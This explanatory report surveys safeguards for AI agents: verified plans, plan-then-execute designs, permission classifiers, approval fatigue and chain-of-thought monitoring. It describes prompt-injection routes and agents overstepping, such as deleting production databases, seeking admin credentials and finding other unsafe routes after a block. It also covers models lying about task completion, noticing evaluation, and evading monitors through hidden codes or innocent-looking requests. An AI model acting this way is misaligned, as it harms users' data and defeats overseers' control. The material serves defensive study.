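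Zhu and Wang's system tracks the order of actions, the resources involved and whether the facts are still current. It prevented every forbidden outcome in 48 test cases where the agent's plan drifted, and it completed all 48 harmless counterparts. A comparison mechanism that tracked only the order of actions let violations through in 11 cases, where the problem was something else, such as the resource or outdated information. The researchers constructed these cases in a small, fully defined setting, so the perfect score shows that the logic works but does not predict performance in a real company.

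Every action also has to go through the gate. If a step permits the agent to run any shell command, the agent can delete a database through the shell without calling the deletion tool. A credential that can delete only the six approved databases is a useful backstop, because the cloud provider enforces that limit even when the gate misses the call.

### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most complete systems of this kind. Before any task, a language model drafts formal rules from a company's written policies and tool descriptions, and people check and correct the draft. For each of three benchmarks, this took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 rules.

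For each task, the agent writes its plan as a small program. Each transition between states makes at most one tool call and may have a condition. An automated verifier checks whether each call meets the tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every possible path obeys the rules. If a check fails, the planner receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

Soteria then offers two ways to run the plan. In strict mode, Soteria runs only the tool calls that the plan allows at that point. In the paper's airline example, the agent looks up a reservation and tries to cancel it. The plan requires the agent to check first that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip, so Soteria blocks the cancellation and returns a list of the available actions. The agent makes the check, confirms that the booking is less than 24 hours old, and cancels. If a tool's result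 contradicts its specification, for instance if the reservation still exists after a successful cancellation, Soteria stops the run, because the verification relied on the tool working as described.

In guided mode, the plan is a shrinking to-do list that the agent may depart from, and a separate monitor blocks only calls that break a rule. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan omits the lookup. Strict mode refuses the lookup, while guided mode allows it because reading a reservation breaks no rule.

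The benchmark results come from guided mode, so they do not measure the drawbacks of strict binding. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models tested.

| Benchmark | Completed without enforcement | Completed without enforcement or violations | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, without and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, 50 tasks | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32, $0.80 |
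| Retail service, 114 tasks | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37, $0.64 |
| Toolathlon, 43 long tasks with files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97, $0.43 |

The researchers recorded no violations with any model under Soteria, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because the monitor blocks exactly what they count as a violation, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The ablation, in which they added the system's parts one at a time, is more informative. It shows that having a good plan in the agent's context was not enough to prevent violations. With verified plans but no blocking, GPT-5.4-mini still broke the rules 12 times over the 50 airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash broke them 22 times. Both counts fell to zero when the researchers added the monitor.

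The higher completion rates in customer service come partly from the plan's guidance. Without a plan, Opus often gathered all the information for a retail request and then transferred the customer to a human instead of acting. The advantage may also depend partly on the model and the number of planning attempts. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for a rule-based monitor without a plan, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

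On Toolathlon, enforcement with Soteria reduced the number of tasks Opus completed from 13 to 8 out of 43. Only 5 of the original 13 were completed without a violation. Whether it is worth losing five completed tasks to gain three without violations depends on the rules. Common violations on this benchmark included writing a file without first listing the folder, which is often harmless. Enforcing a rule against deleting a database without a tested backup would justify losing more tasks.

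An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it supports returning a permitted next step with each refusal, as Soteria does.

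### Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

A binding plan protects best against prompt injection if the agent writes it before reading anything an outsider could have written, an approach known as plan-then-execute. An influential version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It extends a pattern from the software developer Simon Willison in which one model plans and a separate model reads untrusted material.

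*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, explains how CaMeL works. The planning model writes a program, and an interpreter runs it and calls the tools. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or a date. The interpreter gives each value labels that govern how the program may use it, and before each tool call a policy function uses these labels to allow or deny the call. An instruction hidden in a web page can reach the reading model but not the planner, so it cannot add a step to the program, though it can still change a value.

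In the cleanup, an instruction in a database description to delete orders-prod as well would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. But if the program deletes every database whose owner field is empty, anyone who can edit that field can clear it for orders-prod, and a permitted step will then delete that live database.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) documents a similar failure in a system with several agents. A user asked the system to send feedback on two websites to their owners. The planner's program fetched each page, pasted its full text into a message as the "feedback", and passed that message to a messaging agent as part of that agent's task. Any instruction on the page would therefore reach an agent that can take actions, through a step the plan permits.

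Fixing the plan early also prevents the agent from adapting it to what it finds. Oota and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on task completion varies. One of their set-ups wrote a full plan in advance and followed it without replanning. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it completed more tasks than the set-up with an unenforced plan in nine, the same share in one and fewer in two. The largest drop was on WebArena, where DeepSeek completed 37% of tasks with the fixed plan and 47% without enforcement. On ALFWorld, a set-up that revised the plan after each step completed more tasks than the fixed-plan set-up with all three models (55–66% against 52–56%). These tests involved no attackers, so they measure only the loss of flexibility.

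A fixed plan has to cover whatever the agent might encounter, so it can be very long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL on simpler office tasks. Few reviewers could understand such a plan before approving it. About 24 of the 40 branches depend on a model's answer, so misleading text on the screen could steer the agent down a harmful path that the plan allows.

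Later designs try to keep some of the protection without a complete program. *PlanGuard* (2026) gives a separate planner only the user's instruction and the list of tools, then compares the agent's calls with the planner's expected actions. *ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict at each step which tools it might use next, and considers any mismatch when auditing the next call. *ActGuard* adapts better to new information, but the agent bases its predictions on a history that may already contain injected text.

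The database cleanup doesn't fit plan-then-execute neatly, because the agent must look at the databases before it can name the ones to delete. Two approvals would solve most of this problem. The user first approves a fixed procedure for listing the databases with their owners and last connections, then approves a list of the specific databases to delete, by identifier. An injection could still influence which databases appear on that list, but nothing the agent reads after the second approval could add to it.

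### When a changed plan must go back for approval

Plans have to change during a run, so someone must decide in advance which changes the agent can make by itself. Four kinds should return to the reviewer:

| Change | Example in the cleanup |
|---|---|
| New resource | The agent wants to delete a seventh database, or one of the same name in another account |
| New permission | A deletion fails, and the agent requests an administrator's credential |
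| New irreversible step | The agent wants to delete the exported copies to save space |
| Failed precondition | Someone has connected to search-test since the approval |

The agent can make other changes without a new approval. It can look up more information with the access it already has, delete the databases in a different order, or leave one of them alone. But it must not drop a protective step. If the trial restore of a backup fails, for example, the agent might check only that the backup file exists and mark the step complete. Zhu and Wang list replacing a failed goal with an easier one among the threats their system must stop. Under the rules above, this substitution counts as a failed precondition.

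Stricter rules would interrupt people often. If every missing or reordered step required a new approval, 32% to 88% of the runs in Oota and colleagues' experiment would have stopped at least once, depending on the model and benchmark. These interruptions would add to the permission prompts that already wear people down.

Approving a plan means little if the rules on the agent's permissions are loose. Each click on an "always allow" button widens those permissions, and Wang and colleagues found no systematic way to narrow them again in the 21 products they examined. They also cite the coding agent Replit, which deleted a production database in July 2025 after a configuration gave it write access to live systems during development work.

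The agent can ease the trade-off by grouping its requests to the reviewer. When search-test fails its recheck, the agent can set that deletion aside, finish the other approved deletions, and then submit all its proposed changes together. The reviewer should see only what differs from the approved plan, with the reason for each change, and any new permission should expire when the run ends. People reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts, so one revised plan may well get more attention than a series of prompts.

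An organisation can then track how many of these requests reviewers reject. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, the rules may be too strict, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the requests. Planting bad changes among the requests, as in plan review, would show which explanation is right.

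## Checking each action before it runs

A plan covers only the actions that someone foresaw. For any other action, the harness needs a way to decide whether to run the requested tool call. This check has to be fast, because an agent can request hundreds of calls in one run, and it has to interrupt people rarely enough that they don't switch it off.

### Rules first, judgement last

Coding agents usually apply fixed rules first, then a sandbox, and ask a person or a model only about what remains. The details differ between products. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model replaces the user as approver. Anthropic describes three tiers:

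1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with specific commands that the user has chosen to allow always.
2. Another rule allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that version control lets a person review them later.
3. A model, called the classifier, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

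Codex relies more on its sandbox. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and must request approval to go outside it, for example to reach the network or edit a file elsewhere. The user, or a second agent described in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, approves or denies the request.

Every command in the database cleanup contacts the cloud account, so in either product each one would reach the last stage unless the user had written a rule allowing it. Only that stage takes the user's request into account. If an earlier rule is too broad, the commands it allows run without review.

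*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found guardrail failures in 147. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's file tools did not apply to its shell, so the agent could use a shell command to do what the restriction was meant to prevent. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command instead of its effect. Such a filter may block the standard delete command but allow a line of Python that deletes the same file. These counts show ways that guardrails fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people mostly report things that went wrong.

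Users also loosen the rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules permit any Python or Node script, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, so that the most dangerous commands still reach the classifier.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. From version 2.1.283, new terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As a result, a model now makes decisions that many users used to make themselves at permission prompts.

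### How Anthropic's classifier decides

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. The harness removes all of the agent's prose and all tool outputs.

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. An agent that wants to delete a seventh database might write that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and a model that reads this may accept the claim. Tool results are withheld because prompt injections enter through them. If a database description contains an instruction to delete orders-prod, the agent may obey it, but the classifier sees only a command to delete a live database that the user did not mention.

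Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's prose or tool results, it cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a database the user never mentioned or made it up. Anthropic tested alternatives on its set of overeager actions. Adding the prose and tool results made the classifier perform worse. Withholding the user's messages along with the prose and tool results gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

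The classifier's instructions tell it to judge a command by its actual effect rather than its appearance, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It compares the action with more than twenty default block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources and bypassing review. It then considers a short list of exceptions and, finally, what the user intended. An organisation can edit the rules and list the systems it trusts.

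The check runs in two stages to save time and money. In the first, the model is told to err towards blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage receives the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and it can overturn the block. Only the instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

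When the system blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control to a person. If no one is available, it ends the run.

Probably none of this would have saved the orders-test database. The user had agreed to a list that included it, and the classifier checks what the user authorised, not whether the user knew enough to authorise it. The classifier would be more likely to stop the agent that hits a permission error and looks for an administrator's credential, which is close to one of Anthropic's examples of an action to block.

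### What 52 cases can tell you

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch what the first missed. It also adds a miss each time it wrongly overturns a block. Here it removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through roughly five more of the 52 overeager actions.

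The classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%. If the 52 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method would run from about 9% to 30%, so someone planning around these figures should allow for the classifier missing nearly a third of overeager actions. The false alarm rate is much more certain, at 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but treated something the user had said as permission for it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. In the cleanup, "remove the unused test databases" sounds like permission to delete a seventh test database that the agent discovers halfway through, or the exported copies of the first six. Anthropic says it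 has tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but has found no change that does more good than harm.

Consent is hard to judge because people rarely state its limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when those limits are missing. They gave agents harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of the production passwords. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user consented to. Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions was 17.1% without that statement and zero with it. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower, because these runs had no permission classifier and the researchers selected tasks that would tempt a careless agent. Still, writing down what the agent may touch seems to be one of the easiest precautions, and it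 also gives a classifier something definite to compare the action with.

The harness, the program around the model, also made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the harness. Qu and colleagues found the lowest rates in OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before continuing.

The classifier can miss most harmful actions when the user's request is ambiguous. For *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk. They assessed 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of all the actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Among the 160 actions the classifier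 did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues fairly present this as a stress test rather than a contradiction of Anthropic's 17%. Cleanup tasks had the worst results, with 92.9% missed. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record the system's state, and the second tier allows such edits without approval. Edits inside a project can therefore do harm if a company keeps its infrastructure settings there.

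Anthropic has changed the classifier since both sets of figures were produced. In a two-week trial, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

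Trajectory Labs ran another outside test for Anthropic with 720 attempted prompt injections, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Most of this resistance came from the models themselves, since an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against them without the classifier.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's reviewer is itself a Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its work with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent took a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720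 requests.

OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier. It receives a shortened record of the run that typically includes the agent's messages to the user and the tools' output, though not the hidden chain of thought. It can also look things up with read-only access, but rarely does. In the cleanup, it could read the lookup result that named finance as the owner of orders-test, and Anthropic's classifier could not. But it would also read any instruction planted in a database description. No published test compares the two designs on the same cases with the same underlying model, so it is hard to say which is better.

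Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. The other 0.9% may include correct refusals of requests that users approved without enough scrutiny, as well as false alarms. On synthetic cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure for prompt injections drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say that most of the additional misses were not serious, and that they often agreed with the reviewer's judgement.

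Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions is not directly comparable with auto mode's 17%, because OpenAI wrote its cases for the test and Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed a much smaller share of synthetic examples of data leaks than of real overeager actions, though these are also different kinds of harm.

OpenAI reports that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised. The reviewer never examines actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can still ruin any file it has permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues also say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could submit requests that look innocent.

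If the reviewer wrongly denies an action, the user can approve it for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action, so approving one deletion does not approve the next. The retry goes back through the reviewer, which can still refuse it if the organisation's policy forbids users from overriding that kind of denial.

### Commands whose text hides their effect

A careful reviewer can still be wrong if the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary build files, in *Shall We Approve?*. What it removes depends on a file in the project, so the same command can clear a single build folder in one project and delete the source code and its entire history in another.

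Their system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled and records what happens, while holding the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted.
4. A model compares the report with the user's task.
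5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one recorded case, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read a file of passwords and then tried to contact outside servers. The connections failed because the network was disabled, and the model blocked the command.

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems, using the same model as the agent in every test. On 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. On 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks, which had the same request and command but a safe tool. One of the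 six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but with a different model as its classifier, so the results do not measure Anthropic's product. The researchers also built the second set of tasks themselves, to target the weakness that Caper addresses.

A rehearsal like this works for files in a container, which can be restored afterward. A cloud database is on someone else's servers, so restoring a snapshot of the agent's container won't undo its deletion. For the cleanup, the nearest equivalent would be a deletion tool that first lists everything it is about to remove, including the automated snapshots, and sends that list to whoever decides whether to proceed.

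### People who approve too much

Before auto mode, users made these decisions by answering prompts, and many still do. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

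Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is a better test. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused. A research vendor had hired them for what they thought was a coding study, and nothing dangerous could run. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

People refused fewer of the dangerous commands later in sessions, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Showing people fewer prompts would help, but testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, before fatigue had much time to set in.

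The artificial setting could exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. The task also suited the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous, and it is known to be weak on actions the user seems to have partly agreed to. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how it handles the kind of cases that produced the 17% miss rate.

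Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It published the study in the article announcing auto mode as the default, which also claimed that business customers who adopt the feature ship about 25% more code changes. An independent replication would be valuable, but even a good deal of bias would not account for the whole gap. If developers working on their own systems were four times as attentive as the testers, they would still catch only 54%.

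The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode and probably chose differently for different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each group, and another model graded the harm.

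For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. That advice is reasonable only if the reviewers pay far more attention than the testers did.

### What developers say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they have become less careful over time (people could choose more than one answer). One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

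In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If that is true, a deletion prompt in the cleanup would get more attention than most, although the sixth in a row would no longer be unexpected.

These are self-reports, and they may well be flattering. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers more specific questions and got less reassuring answers. They found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Care in reviewing code evidently doesn't carry over to commands, since the share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, which is not significantly different from the 67% among the rest.

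Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Warning staff about approval fatigue is therefore unlikely to fix it. However, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of changed code approved fewer destructive commands without review, possibly because a list of changes gives them something concrete to examine.

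Permission prompts often give the user too little information to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of this problem. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt does not show what the script contains. A useful prompt would include the same facts as a checkable plan step. For the deletion of orders-test, it would show who owns orders-test and whether a copy exists elsewhere, as well as the deletion command.

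### Asking people to write the rules in advance

An alternative is to let users set their limits once, when they are calm, instead of interrupting them all day. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

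One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, the rule writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that decided on everything, a statistically significant difference. They were 14.5 points behind the model group, but that difference was no longer significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

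The rules did little because participants mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to a prompt, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had the participant's explicit approval. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but the study wasn't designed to explain the result. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

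A "never" rule blocked 31 excessive actions without interrupting anyone. For the cleanup, it makes sense to write a few such rules for actions that should never happen, such as deleting a database with a production label. An "ask" rule is worth having only if the person who gets the question will read it and knows the answer.

The group that decided on every action stopped 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts, written in plain language about familiar things like money and messages. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but the contrast suggests that people can catch many excessive actions and may do poorly when they face hundreds of prompts about shell commands.

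### From error rates to alarms

With a false alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a run of 500 harmless checked actions has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰). The average is two per run. If each false alarm stopped the work until a person responded, most overnight runs would be stalled by morning, so both vendors return the denial to the agent and let it try another way.

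The more surprising calculation concerns what an alarm means. Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Nobody has published a reliable value for *p*, so suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. With auto mode's rates from March, a million actions would divide like this:

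| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,000 | 995,900 | 999,900 |

Of 4,083 alarms, 83 (2%) are real. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, about 17% of alarms would be real. With the first stage alone, at the original rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 85,000 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in 900 would be real. The second stage adds misses, but it makes the system usable by cutting false alarms to 4,000.

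If every blocked action went to a security team, the team would find about 48 false alarms for each real one. It is better to let the agent recover from ordinary denials and alert a person only to repeated ones or those that involve an irreversible action on something valuable.

False alarms also make a count of denials poor evidence that a check is working. Gusto, a payroll company, saw a denial in about 10% of its auto mode sessions, which Anthropic offers as a sign that the classifier is working. That may be right, but at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a denial even if every action were harmless. Someone has to read a sample of the denials to find out whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

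The bottom row of the table accounts for most of the workload, but the 17 dangerous actions that got through matter more. Even if the guess about *p* were right, that number could be anywhere from 9 to 30 because the miss rate is uncertain.

### Who checks the checker

When one model checks another's actions, both may fail in the same way. If the checker has learned the same habits as the agent, it may approve a bad action for the same reason the agent proposed it. In the worst case, the checker could share a misaligned agent's aims and let harmful actions through on purpose.

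A trusted monitor is a model that its operators have grounds to believe does not share the failings or aims of the agent it checks. They often choose an older or smaller model, reasoning that a less capable model is less able to pursue a hidden aim undetected and that people have had longer to test it and watch it in use. Their judgement is based on evidence, but it can be wrong.

A weaker checker may not understand what it approves. A capable agent can, without intending to deceive, write a long script that deletes databases as a side effect, and a small model may mistake the script for routine maintenance. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes when judging consent, a task that seems to need a capable model.

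Both vendors still face this trade-off. Anthropic's auto mode launched with a classifier running on Sonnet 4.6, and Auto-review launched with GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Each checker comes from the same company as the agents it normally supervises. Making the decision in a separate call helps because the checker isn't working to finish the task, so the boundary doesn't get in its way, but the checker may still make the same errors of judgment as the agent.

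Giving the checker a simpler task can ease the trade-off. A small model, or even a plain rule, can confirm that a command deletes only one database, which is on the approved list and labelled "test", but cannot reliably work out what a 200-line script will do to a cloud account. An organisation can therefore require the agent to make each irreversible change through a simple, single-purpose tool, and have the checker refuse any command it cannot interpret. The agent will sometimes have to rewrite harmless commands, but this takes much less work than restoring a database. A checker that judges each step by itself, however capable or trustworthy, would still miss harm spread over several steps that each look acceptable.

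## Reading the agent's reasoning

An action check evaluates a command, but the same command can come from very different reasoning. Suppose the agent in the database cleanup is about to delete orders-test. Its chain of thought may say only that nobody has connected for 30 days. Or it may express doubt because the description mentions a quarterly finance report, then conclude that the agent will delete the database anyway because the user asked for a cleanup. A reasoning monitor that reads this doubt before the harness runs the command can stop the deletion. In the first case, the agent has made an honest mistake, and its reasoning contains no doubt for the monitor to detect.

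Reasoning can also reveal an intention several steps before the agent acts on it. If the agent writes that it will look for an administrator's credential if a deletion fails, the monitor has a warning before anything has failed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that misbehaving models often state their aim openly, with phrases such as "Let's sabotage". An agent that obeys a prompt injection may write, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

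An agent's reasoning is sometimes the only evidence of what it knew when it acted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. Astra often asked for permission to take certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A log of its actions would have shown only the request, the reply and the next step.

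Reading the reasoning can also reduce confidence in a good test result. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests as substantial evidence about its alignment.

### How it differs from a plan

An agent writes a plan to get a reviewer's approval, whereas it uses its chain of thought to work through the task. An agent that intends to delete a seventh database can leave the deletion out of its plan, but may still mention it in its chain of thought while working out the commands.

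This text is useful evidence partly because of how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Korbak and colleagues explain that the score normally depends on the final result, so the reasoning affects it only by helping the model get there. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, including an intention to misbehave. But when a user asks an ordinary chat model to "think step by step", its reasoning is part of the answer, and developers have already trained it to make answers look helpful and harmless.

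A summary of the reasoning is weaker evidence than the full text because it may omit the one sentence that matters. Many developers provide only a summary. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2025) compared models from several companies but had to exclude Claude 4 and the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series because outside users could get only summaries. An organisation that uses such models depends on the vendor to monitor the full text.

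### The argument for monitoring, and the objections

Korbak and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which makes their paper a rare joint position among competitors. Their case for monitoring rests on three premises:

1. Hard tasks need written reasoning.
2. The text reflects what drives the action.
3. A monitor can understand the text.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which need written reasoning for hard tasks. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and while it produces one token (a word or part of a word), information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes it down and reads it again. The model must therefore write out intermediate results when a calculation has more consecutive steps than its layers can perform. Models also tend to write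 out reasoning when they don't need to, but training could change that.

The objection is that a harmful action can be easy, such as deleting a live database with one command. Guan and colleagues gave models tasks that were impossible because a tool or some information was missing, and tested whether a monitor could tell when the model lied about completing them. In some cases the reasoning contained no sign of the lie, probably because the model didn't need to reason to tell it.

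Models can also do more and more without written reasoning. OpenAI reports that the set of tasks Astra can do with its reasoning switched off is "greatly expanded" compared with earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. New designs could weaken the premise further by letting a model repeat internal steps without producing text. Press reports say Astra uses such a design, called a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

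There is reason to expect the text to reflect what drives the action, since training keeps reasoning that helps the model succeed. But Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which it can fail to do so, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer.
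- The model benefits from the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether the answer gets worse.
- The wording carries a hidden code. Researchers paraphrase the text, keeping its apparent meaning, and see whether the model then does worse.

Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor needs only enough of the model's thinking to predict something specific, such as whether the agent will do harm. Reasoning that omits half of what influenced the agent is still useful if the other half mentions the seventh database. This answers the objection only when the text contains something incriminating. If the text looks innocent, the harmful reasoning may have taken place inside the model without being written down.

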